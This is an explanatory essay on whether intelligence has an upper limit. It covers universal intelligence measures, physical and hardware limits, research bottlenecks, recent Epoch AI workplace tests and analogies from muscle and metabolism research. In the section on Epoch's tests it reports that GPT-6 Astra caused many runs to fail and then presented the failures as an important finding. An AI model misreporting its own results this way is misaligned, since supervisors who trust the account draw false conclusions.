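Researchers have also approached the question by defining the most intelligent agent possible. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Hutter and Shane Legg, who both later contributed to *From AGI to ASI*, set out a measure of intelligence that applies to any agent. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing.

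In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

The Legg-Hutter measure combines an agent's results across every environment that a computer program could generate. The calculation has three steps:

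1. For each environment μ, find the total reward *V* that the agent π can expect to collect. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1.
2. Find the environment's complexity *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
3. Multiply the expected reward by 2^(−*K*), and add up the results for all environments.

In symbols, the agent's universal intelligence is

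Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit description gives about one in a million. The weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2*k*^4 − 20*k*^3 + 70*k*^2 − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

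This measure favors breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it could only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, since it could learn a little in almost any environment.

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It uses Solomonoff induction to assign a probability to each environment it might be in, and updates these probabilities after each observation. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the greatest expected total reward.

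No computer can run AIXI, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact Legg-Hutter score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only "asymptotically computable" and approximates it to build a practical test. Programmers can also approximate AIXI, and these approximations can improve with more compute. However, according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for steady gains in intelligence.

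So intelligence has a ceiling under this definition, but nobody knows how far below it people are. *Universal Intelligence* gives no score for humans, for lack of experimental results, but says they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling the human senses. Hutter cannot rule out that humans are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, but he sees no good argument for it and finds it more plausible that the progression from worms to dogs to humans could continue.

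A small gap in score could also matter a lot. Hutter compares it to a race in which the winner finishes a split second ahead and takes the whole prize. Even if humans were close to AIXI's score, a machine that scored slightly higher might still win most contests against them.

The ceiling also depends on the choice of reference computer (roughly, the programming language), because that choice affects the length of the shortest program. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable reference computers changes every length by at most a small constant, but a difference of 30 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that if one reference computer defines AIXI and a suitably chosen different one defines the score, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable agent, however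 simple, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum for some choice of reference computer.

Others object to the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This is a precise version of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that there is no neutral way to weight tasks. AIXI also cannot show whether the best machines people could actually build would be slightly or vastly better than humans.

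### Limits from physics and logic

Physics sets firmer limits. Landauer's principle gives the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information:

*kT* ln 2 ≈ 0.69 *kT*,

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Bremermann's limit caps the rate at which a given mass can compute, at roughly 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. The Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of finite size and energy can hold.

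The speed of light restricts large machines in particular. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so in a computer that takes a billion steps a second, parts that must exchange signals at every step cannot be much further apart than that. A signal would take about 42 milliseconds, or 42 million steps, to cross a computer as wide as the Earth. The parts of very large machines would therefore have to work largely independently, more like the members of a society than like a single mind.

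Hutter thinks today's computers are so far from these limits that reaching them would transform the world, even though progress would then stop. Limited energy and matter might stop progress sooner. Ord notes that the Sun is one of roughly 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and that expanding beyond the solar system would be slow.

Mathematics also imposes limits. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually halt. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, suggests that many problems become unmanageable as they grow. Perfect play in chess, for example, would require a search too large for even very advanced computers.

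Such results rarely predict what a superintelligence could do. A program doesn't have to play perfect chess to beat every human, and a good approximation often takes a tiny fraction of the work of an exact solution. To rule out a practical ability, researchers would have to prove that a problem is hard even to approximate. Genewein and colleagues explain that such proofs are scarce, and that often the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to build one and run it. The same mathematical limits presumably apply to people, so they give no reason to expect a ceiling at the human level.

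### How efficient is the brain?

One way to estimate the headroom above the brain is to compare its energy use with Landauer's minimum. Cells get their energy by splitting a molecule called ATP, which releases about 20 *kT* each time. According to *Cytoskeletal Signaling*, a chemical synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses about 10,000 ATP molecules to transmit one bit. That comes to

10,000 × 20 *kT* = 200,000 *kT*,

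or about 290,000 times the minimum of 0.69 *kT*. Sending a bit as a neural spike takes between a million and ten million ATP molecules, which is roughly 30 million to 300 million times the minimum.

The comparison is loose, because Landauer's principle concerns erasing a bit and a synapse transmits one. Practical devices may also be unable to reach the minimum. *Brain activity and cognition* calls the physical lower bounds unrealistic for the brain, partly because its networks are so redundant and noisy. A reliable machine might also need a large safety margin.

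Ma and Guo (2026) reach a very different answer in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. They model groups of neurons as spheres that store information in the timing of their electrical activity, and calculate that Landauer's minimum for the brain's information processing is 2.37 watts. They estimate that the brain actually uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, only 1.26 times the minimum. By the same standard, modern computers use about a billion times their minimum. If this is correct, evolution has left almost no room to improve the brain's energy efficiency.

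The result depends heavily on how much information we assume the brain processes. At body temperature, 2.37 watts would be enough to erase about 8 × 10^20 bits a second, or some nine billion per neuron. Ma and Guo base the figure on a maximum estimate and call it "merely a rough reference". If the true amount were a thousand times smaller, the brain's efficiency would be about 0.08 percent. An energy audit cited in *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* gives some independent reason to think the estimate is too high. In that audit, computing in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses only 0.1 watts, while long-distance communication uses 3.5. If most erasure happens during computing, the cortex has too little power to erase bits at anything near the rate Ma and Guo's model implies.

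Brains are still much more efficient than today's computers on many tasks. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A brain could run on that much energy for about 5,700 years. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because developers train a model once and can then copy it as often as they like, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

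Energy efficiency limits what a mind can do only if its energy supply is fixed. A person cannot double the power going to the brain, but an engineer can connect more chips. The supercomputer that *Information Thermodynamics* mentions for a realistic brain simulation draws about 400,000 watts, as much as 20,000 brains. Such a machine is expensive to run, so chips' lower efficiency may well delay powerful AI or make it scarce, but it does not limit what AI can eventually do. And if Ma and Guo are right, brains have almost reached their energy limit, while chips could still become about a billion times more efficient.

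### Similar brains and the difficulty of design

Even if intelligence far above the human level is possible, reaching it could be slow and difficult. Some people expect quick progress because human brains are so alike. They reason that if a slow learner and Einstein can have almost identical brains, the range of human intelligence must be narrow, and AI will cross it almost as soon as it reaches the bottom.

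Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this inference. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some can do hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which would take an afternoon to repair because the car already contains almost all the design work of a fast one. An inventor whose own first car is nearly as fast as the slowest of them therefore can't assume that catching up with the rest will be quick, because developing a rocket car from scratch might take two centuries.

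Differences in intelligence between people could have a similar explanation. If they come largely from harmful mutations, their range depends on how quickly new mutations appear and how quickly natural selection removes them. Grace points out that people would then vary just as much whether a better brain was easy or hard to design, so we can learn little about that difficulty from the variation.

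Grace's objection is more about the pace of progress than its limit. Replying to a reader, she agreed that AI far beyond human abilities is likely, though she did not see how the similarity of human brains supported that conclusion. Her explanation also supports Yudkowsky's argument that geniuses are a poor guide to what other kinds of mind could do, since geniuses may be people whose brains happen to have few faults.

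The rocket-car analogy fits AI development less well now than it did in 2015. Grace doubted that AI researchers would have a good design and only need to build better versions of it. Since then, much of the progress in AI has come from training larger versions of broadly similar neural networks on more data, so large gains have not always required a fundamentally new design. Genewein and colleagues expect the returns from this approach to diminish eventually. Developers would then need the kind of new ideas that Grace thought could take a long time to find.

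## The case that data, experiments and hardware set the limit

AI might keep getting more intelligent but become only slightly more useful if it runs short of something else it needs, such as data, equipment or time. Economists call these complementary inputs.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He used the economic idea of a marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of an input. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he gave the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Amodei suggested thinking about intelligence the same way and asking which other inputs limit progress when intelligence is very high.

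He had in mind AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in such numbers that he called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists five factors that he expected to limit even this:

- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need new data, which nobody can produce instantly.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex.
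- People may resist a change, or a process may be unable to do without them.
- The laws of physics set hard limits.

The laws of physics would constrain any mind, but people can end a shortage of data by collecting more, and they can change their rules and habits.

Amodei still seems to hold this view. He repeats his definition of powerful AI in a follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier work. But Amodei's emphasis has changed. In 2024 he thought using AI to build better AI would have a smaller effect than people might imagine, because of diminishing returns to intelligence. In a passage Lockwood quotes from the follow-up, he writes that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor. The two statements are compatible, since an AI could design its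 successor and still have to wait for enough chips to train it.

### How much a bottleneck slows a project

Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which people spend seven thinking and three waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten times faster cuts the seven years to 0.7, but it still has to wait for three. The project then takes 3.7 years, which is 2.7 times faster. With infinitely fast thinking it would take three years, which is only 3.3 times faster. In general, if waiting takes up a share *w* of the original time and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

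1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

The overall speedup can never exceed 1/*w*, where *w* is the share of the original time spent on steps that don't get faster. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

The calculation assumes that the AI needs the same experiments as people. A better planner might need fewer, by choosing more informative ones or replacing some with simulations. The table shows how many times faster the ten-year project becomes if the waiting time shrinks in proportion to the number of experiments.

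| Experiments still needed | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Half | 4.5 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| One in ten | 10 | 27 | 33 |

Once an AI thinks much faster than people, better judgement about what to test helps more than extra speed. If it already thinks ten times faster, another tenfold increase in speed raises the overall gain from 2.7 to 3.3, while halving the number of experiments instead raises it to 4.5.

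Nobody knows how many experiments better thinking could make unnecessary. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, considers whether a superintelligent AI would be three times as productive as people at AI research or a thousand times. Three times would be about right if each breakthrough depends on a long series of small results that nobody can skip. For the figure to be a thousand, human researchers would have to be constantly missing breakthroughs they could have made with the data they already had. In the ten-year project, a threefold gain is possible without cutting any experiments. A thousandfold gain would require cutting them to about one in 300, even if thinking took no time.

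Second Thoughts offers Darwin as evidence that people miss discoveries they could make from known facts. The results of natural selection are everywhere, so many people before him could have come up with the theory. But an example like this shows only that people could have made some discoveries earlier without new facts, which isn't true of every discovery. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, for instance, researchers may have no way to find out until many thousands of people have taken it.

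Simulation has a similar limitation, because a programmer has to know a good deal about a system to simulate it accurately. AlphaFold can spare biologists much of the work of measuring protein structures, but it learned from structures that biologists had already measured.

A person's attention can also be the scarce input. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, spent more than 100 hours building an AI system to handle his email. *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?* (Dettmers, 2026) gives the example of an email that takes one minute to read and 30 seconds to answer. Even if the AI wrote a perfect reply instantly, he would still have to read the email, so he could work at most 1.5 times as fast. In practice he also had to find and read the AI's draft, which took 10 to 30 seconds, and editing it could take another minute. When he timed himself,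 he was faster using ordinary Gmail. Dettmers still thinks AI should write more than 90 percent of code and text.

### Whether chips are reaching their limit

Dettmers also thinks AI is running out of room to grow because of its hardware. Chollet claims that steady progress in science takes exponentially growing resources, and Dettmers extends this claim to every field in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Suppose each equal step in AI capability takes ten times as much compute as the last. If chips provide ten times as much compute per dollar by each new step, developers can pay the same amount each time. If chips stop improving and the first step costs $1 billion, the second costs $10 billion, the third $100 billion and the fourth $1 trillion.

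According to Dettmers, chips have stopped improving on the measure that matters, performance for the price. He writes that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation, peaked on this measure around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have found further gains in features that they can add only once, such as lower precision. A chip that stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32 can move twice as many numbers at once, and manufacturers have since moved to 8 bits and then 4. They cannot keep halving for long, and Dettmers, who has published research on the best number formats, says that manufacturers already use them.

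Memory is the other difficulty. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they improve data movement less, because much of a large memory is far from the processor. Most of a modern chip's area is already memory. Dettmers says that engineers could easily fit far more arithmetic units onto a chip, but that the memory could not supply data fast enough to use them all.

That leaves improvements in the way groups of chips work together, which he expects to run out in 2026 or 2027. He concludes that there is "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He also thinks the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, is close to the physical optimum, so a superintelligence would find little to improve in either the chips or the design.

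Dettmers argues that human brains cannot grow larger because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply two bigger brains, and that computers are close to the same kind of limit. However, a computer's energy supply can be increased, unlike a brain's. Cost may eventually stop companies from adding chips and power, but that depends on how much people will pay for better AI.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied a week after the essay appeared. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers use current chips far below their capacity, and that designing software and hardware together could improve performance about tenfold. In a debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he added that developers trained today's models on older hardware, so the benefits of the latest chips have yet to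 appear.

Fu is probably right that there is slack, but using it up is also a one-time gain. Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective compute grows about elevenfold each year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would equal less than a year of growth, so it would delay a hardware limit without removing it.

Longer thinking time may be another gain that is hard to repeat. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, more than two-thirds of the improvement in "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, came from letting them think for longer. But there are too few chips to let models think for 10 or 100 minutes about ordinary questions, and manufacturers cannot increase supply as quickly as developers increased thinking time. Analysts therefore came to expect slower progress.

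Evidence from 2026 shows no slowdown so far. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, four points above the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, when GPT-6 Astra's score was 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the new record was above that trend. Stewart (2026) also reports, in *The Epoch Brief*, that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology in history.

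The first of Dettmers's two years has passed without a plateau, but the second runs until the end of 2027. His claim about chips could still be correct, because scores and prices also improve when developers write better software. Dettmers also warned that software advances might matter more than scale and leave companies with data centres worth much less than they cost. If that happens, hardware will have limited progress less than his deadline implies.

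### Three ways AI could transform production

On Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives three reasons to expect large productivity gains even if individual AI systems never become much smarter than the best people.

The first is copying, which Smith compares to discovering how to make more land in any city. Stewart cites an Epoch AI estimate that nearly two billion AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could soon exist. That upper bound assumes the agents all run on cheap models.

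Adding more thinkers does not shorten the three years of waiting in the earlier example unless they can run experiments in parallel. Smith accepts that physical tasks need physical machines, and he expects better batteries to help robots spread. A robot the size of an ant could take instructions from a data centre the size of a football field. But companies would have to build those robots, and expanding factories takes longer than copying a program.

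Smith's second route is tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but cannot write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. If one were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody, even at Zeiss, knows exactly how the company makes them so smooth, because each employee knows different tricks and may not be aware of all of them. Chinese refiners of rare earths, a group of metals that are difficult to separate, have built up similar knowledge over four decades.

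A rival could give its workers smart glasses and sensor gloves, put more sensors around the plant, and have an AI look for small improvements in the recordings. Many of its suggestions would fail, but the plant could quickly adopt the successful ones and try again. This would address the shortage of data directly, because workers would produce the data while doing their ordinary jobs. The method should work best where a trial takes minutes and mistakes do little harm, and would help less with a product that takes ten years to wear out.

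The third possibility is that AI could exploit regularities too complicated for people to grasp, which Smith calls "cloud laws". Linguists searched for decades for simple rules to explain how people communicate, with little success. Language models now write fluently, although nobody fully understands how. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas or turbulent air might have similar patterns, which AI could use even if nobody could explain them in a textbook.

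Language may be an unusually favourable case because people had already written so much of it down. Engineers can produce plenty of data about turbulence in a wind tunnel. Economists cannot rerun a recession to get more data, so if cloud laws exist in economics, there may be too little data to find them.

### High scores and unfinished work

Smith says most people still live much as they did before AI became so capable. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted in Noahpinion, attributes this to governance and other "frictions". Staff at Epoch AI found another possible reason when they checked whether AI could do their own jobs.

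In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe grading the results against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand a task over to a model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

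A supervisor would have rejected any of this work from a human employee or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited other models' output to so short a length that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A supervisor who missed the mistake would have drawn a false conclusion, so a person still had to check everything.

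Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a new round in November, and again no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although they were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

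These are a few tasks from one organisation, but the 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores suggests that benchmarks don't measure some abilities that matter at work. The results only partly support the idea that other inputs set the limit, because the models were working on computer tasks and their worst mistakes were failures of judgement. The scarce input was the time people spent finding and correcting those mistakes, and a model with better judgement would need less of it.

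Useful output can therefore jump when quality passes a threshold. A report with one serious error may save its reader little time, because the reader has to check all of it to find the error. If the next model makes no such errors, nobody needs to check. Progress from 90 to 100 percent could then be worth more than all the progress before it, which is the reverse of diminishing returns.

Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Amodei expected something similar on a larger scale. He thought other inputs would heavily limit what intelligence could achieve at first, but that intelligence would gradually be used to get around those limits, except where the laws of physics forbid it. A bottleneck limits results under present conditions. If a laboratory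 needs three years for its experiments, that limits what an AI can discover there today but not how intelligent the AI can become, and a faster laboratory would allow more discoveries.

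## Why muscles and metabolism stop improving

Physiologists have found several different causes for plateaus in strength, endurance and energy use. A chemical signal restrains muscle growth, for example, while digestion seems to limit how much energy a runner can use month after month. The informal argument from the body treats these plateaus as examples of one general pattern that should also hold for artificial minds. But one cause might carry over to computers even if another doesn't, so Hesse's and Bartha's tests for analogies have to be applied to each separately.

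### How muscles respond to training

Weight training consists of sets, each a series of lifts without a rest. Pelland, Remmert and colleagues combined 67 studies in *The Resistance Training Dose-Response* (2024) to find out what extra sets achieve. The studies had 2,058 participants in total, who were 25 years old on average and trained for about ten weeks. The researchers fitted seven kinds of curve to the results and chose the ones that fitted best.

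A square-root curve, which keeps getting flatter but has no ceiling, best fit the gains in muscle size. Four sets a week produced a detectable increase, which Pelland and colleagues put at about 2 percent. Another increase that large took roughly six more sets, and past 30 sets a week it took 12 or 13 more. A reciprocal curve, which does approach a ceiling, best fit the gains in strength. One set a week produced a detectable gain of about 4 percent, but beyond about four sets, adding more did not consistently produce another such gain. *The Influence of Individual Resistance Training Variables on Muscle Strength*, which analysed 157 articles, also found a plateau in strength.

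So for the same kind of training, whether the curve has a ceiling can depend on what is measured. The choice of curve is uncertain, though, because few studies went beyond 25 sets a week. Pelland and colleagues say their results are also compatible with muscle growth that levels off, or even declines, at very high volumes.

Strength may level off sooner because it is partly a skill. Many participants were probably new to the test lift, so they could improve quickly just by practising it. Experienced powerlifters, by contrast, did not get meaningfully stronger with one to three weekly sets of a lift, but did with three to nine. Part of the plateau in strength may therefore come from beginners who have already learned the easy parts of a movement. Learning a movement is more like training an AI system than growing muscle is.

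Ten-week studies can't show how strong people become after years of training. Steele, Fisher and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Term Time-Course of Strength Adaptation to Minimal Dose Resistance Training*, used the records of 14,690 customers of a gym company, some of which covered almost seven years. The customers were 48 years old on average and trained once a week, doing one set of each of six exercises until they could not do another repetition. They became about 30 to 50 percent stronger in the first year, but after six years they were only 50 to 60 percent stronger than at the start.

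Strength in these records rose in proportion to the logarithm of time. Suppose someone gains 40 percent in the first 52 weeks. On a logarithmic curve, the gain after six years, or 312 weeks, would be

40 × ln 312 / ln 52 ≈ 58 percent.

Reaching 80 percent would take 52^2 = 2,704 weeks, or 52 years. The curve has no ceiling, but people don't live long enough for that to matter much. Steele and colleagues say that strength practically plateaus after one to two years. They could not tell whether a different programme would have overcome the plateau, because everyone in the records followed the same minimal programme.

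### The signal that restrains muscle

The body constantly breaks down muscle protein and builds more, and this turnover alone can produce a plateau. Suppose a person's muscles contain 1,000 grams of protein and lose 1 percent of it each day. The body has to build 10 grams a day to keep them the same size. If training raises production to 12 grams a day, the muscles grow, but the daily loss grows with them. At 1,200 grams the loss is also 12 grams, so the same training only maintains the muscle.

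The person could train more often, but the effect of each workout is temporary. Pelland and colleagues cite evidence that the increase in protein building fades considerably within 48 hours in untrained people and may disappear by then in trained people. Heavy training also causes fatigue, which can reduce performance until the person recovers.

The body also restrains muscle growth directly. Muscle fibres release a protein called myostatin, which circulates in the blood and limits the fibres' growth. According to *The Role of the Skeletal Muscle Secretome*, myostatin suppresses a chemical pathway that promotes growth and activates others that break protein down. The geneticist Se-Jin Lee describes this as negative feedback in *Myostatin* (2022). Myostatin from existing muscle holds back further growth, much as a thermostat turns off the heating when a room is warm enough.

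McPherron, Lawler and Lee disabled the myostatin gene in mice (*Regulation of skeletal muscle mass in mice*, 1997). The animals' individual muscles weighed two to three times as much as those of normal mice, because they had more and thicker fibres. The body therefore actively maintains a mouse's muscles at a set point, which is far below the size that muscle tissue can reach.

Muscles enlarged by the loss of myostatin can grow even further. Lee (2007), in *Quadrupling Muscle Mass in Mice by Targeting TGF-ß Signaling Pathways*, took mice without myostatin and made their muscles produce extra follistatin, a protein that blocks myostatin and related signals. These mice had about four times the normal amount of muscle, or about twice as much as mice that only lacked myostatin. Since they had no myostatin to block, the extra follistatin must have worked by blocking other signals that restrain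 growth.

*Double muscling in cattle due to mutations in the myostatin gene* (1997) identified similar, naturally occurring mutations in two heavily muscled breeds, Belgian Blue and Piedmontese. Researchers have also found one in an unusually muscular boy. Antibodies that block myostatin enlarge the muscles of adult mice, so the signal matters after birth as well as during early development.

Larger muscles are not always proportionately stronger. According to *Antimyostatin Treatment in Health and Disease*, most researchers who measured muscle without myostatin found that it produced less force for its size than normal muscle, and some found no increase in total force. But Degens, Patel and Matsakas (2025), in *Myostatin Knockout Mice Have Larger Muscle Fibers With Normal Function and Morphology*, tested single fibres and found no significant difference in force for a given thickness. The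 evidence that muscle can grow past its normal size is therefore much stronger than the evidence that strength would rise to match. The experiments also don't show how much of a human lifter's plateau is due to myostatin, since skill and fatigue contribute too.

### The limit on sustained energy use

Physiologists often express energy use as a multiple of basal metabolic rate, the rate at which a body uses energy at complete rest. Athletes in an 11-hour triathlon use energy at about nine times this rate, but nobody can keep that up for months.

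*Extreme events reveal an alimentary limit on sustained maximal human energy expenditure* (Thurber, Dugas and colleagues, 2019) studied runners who crossed the United States in up to 20 weeks, covering about a marathon a day, six days a week. To measure energy use, the researchers had the runners drink water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen and tracked how quickly these left their bodies. Three runners whose resting energy use they also measured averaged 3.76 times that rate in the first week and 2.81 times in the last. By then they weighed slightly less and ran slightly less each day, but these changes explained only part of the drop.

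Thurber and colleagues combined these results with data from other long events, including the Tour de France, Arctic treks and pregnancy. The highest multiple of resting expenditure that people sustained fell with the length of the event:

multiple = 8.78 − 2.73 × log10(days).

The formula gives about 6 times resting energy use for ten days, 3.3 times for a hundred and 2.5 times for two hundred. It can't hold indefinitely, because for a thousand days it gives 0.6, which is less energy than people use lying still. It also rests on only 11 data points, and the magazine Outside pointed out that few of them cover the longest durations. The curve alone therefore can't establish a lasting limit of 2.5.

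Better evidence for the limit comes from how much energy people can absorb from food. Thurber and colleagues estimated this from energy use and changes in weight, in endurance events and in experiments where inactive people overate. On average, people absorbed 2.36 times their resting energy expenditure, regardless of how long the event lasted. Because the limit was similar in inactive people, it probably lies in the digestive system or liver rather than in the muscles. Anyone who uses more energy than this has to draw on body fat and other reserves, which eventually run out. *Maximal sustainable energy intake during transatlantic ocean rowing* describes rowers who could not eat enough to cover the energy they used or to maintain their muscles.

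Some Tour de France cyclists and elite Nordic skiers were exceptions, using energy at three to five times their resting rate without losing much weight. They may have been unusual individuals or had special ways of taking in energy, such as glucose infusions.

Best, Sadhir and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-endurance athletes and the metabolic ceiling*, tested the limit on 14 ultra-endurance athletes, who seemed especially likely to exceed it. They measured the athletes' energy use during races and training weeks, then used training records to estimate it over a year. The average was 2.43 times the resting rate over the most demanding 30 weeks and 2.39 over 52 weeks. Four athletes exceeded 2.5, and the highest reached 2.74. A limit near 2.5 therefore seems to hold for most elite athletes, but not as an exact barrier.

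The triathlete Kristian Blummenfelt may be further above the limit. Dasa, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Training volume and total energy expenditure*, measured his energy use at 7,019 to 8,506 kilocalories a day. Even the lower figure would be within the limit only if he burned about 2,800 kilocalories a day at rest, compared with roughly 1,700 for the athletes in the 2025 study. But Dasa and colleagues measured only two periods, and inferred from three years of training records that he probably exceeded the limit for most of that time. He also reported eating much less than he burned, so he may have been using up reserves or underestimating how much he ate.

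Better sports nutrition might raise the limit too. Scientific American's *Is There a Fundamental Limit to Human Metabolism?* reports that some leading ultramarathon runners now consume 500 kilocalories an hour for 15 hours. Bryce Carlson, one of Thurber's co-authors, wonders whether the limit is absolute or "historically contingent".

### A fixed energy budget

The anthropologist Herman Pontzer, another of Thurber's co-authors, has proposed that the body also limits energy use at ordinary levels of activity. If someone starts an exercise routine that burns 300 kilocalories a day, the traditional additive model predicts that their total energy use will rise by 300. Pontzer's constrained model predicts a smaller rise, because the body saves energy elsewhere. *Constrained total energy expenditure and metabolic adaptation to physical activity* (Pontzer, Durazo-Arvizu and colleagues, 2016) found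 that total energy use levelled off among the most active people studied. *The evidence for constrained total energy expenditure in humans and other animals* (Pontzer and Trexler, 2026) later reviewed experiments and found that aerobic exercise raised people's total by only about 30 percent of the expected amount, or 90 kilocalories in this example.

Other researchers disagree. *Physical activity is directly associated with total energy expenditure* found a straight-line relationship across a wide range of activity levels, with no sign that the body saved energy elsewhere. Kevin Davy, who led the research, said in Virginia Tech's *Physical activity increases total daily energy use, study shows* (2025) that more active people burned more calories regardless of body composition. But this observational study compared active people with inactive ones, so it does not show what would happen if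 an inactive person began to exercise. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity* concludes that the evidence does not fully support either model, although an upper limit on energy use probably exists.

If Pontzer is right, the body has a fixed energy budget, so it can use more energy for one activity only by using less for others. The set point for muscle and the digestive limit work differently. A set point restrains a body that could otherwise do more, so blocking the signal can raise output, as it did in the mice. If the gut cannot absorb enough food, blocking a signal elsewhere won't supply the missing energy.

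### Training a body and changing its design

The mice without myostatin had a different design from normal mice; they did not train harder. Animals bred for meat also have a different design. In a 2014 paper, Zuidhof and colleagues compared three kinds of meat chicken that they had raised on the same modern feed. Two came from flocks that breeders had stopped selecting for growth in 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial breed from 2005. At eight weeks, the birds weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms respectively. Since they all ate the same feed, the difference came from breeding.

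These gains had hardly slowed. Weight at eight weeks grew by about 3.4 percent a year between the first two breeds and 3.2 percent a year between the last two. Someone who watched a 1957 chicken level off at its adult weight would have learned almost nothing about what breeders would achieve by 2005. Rapid growth had drawbacks, including bone and joint problems.

Machines can work completely differently from the body. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, published on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that he is much weaker than the strength athlete Olga Liashchuk, who can carry 300 kilograms for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. But Barak and a forklift together would be stronger than Liashchuk. A forklift has no muscle fibres, no myostatin and no need to recover, so the plateau in human strength does not limit it.

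Barak used this comparison to make a different point, that AI could supply intelligence without having goals of its own, as a forklift supplies strength to whoever drives it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that tools extend what people can do, but it also shows why a limit on an unaided person is weak evidence of a limit on machines.

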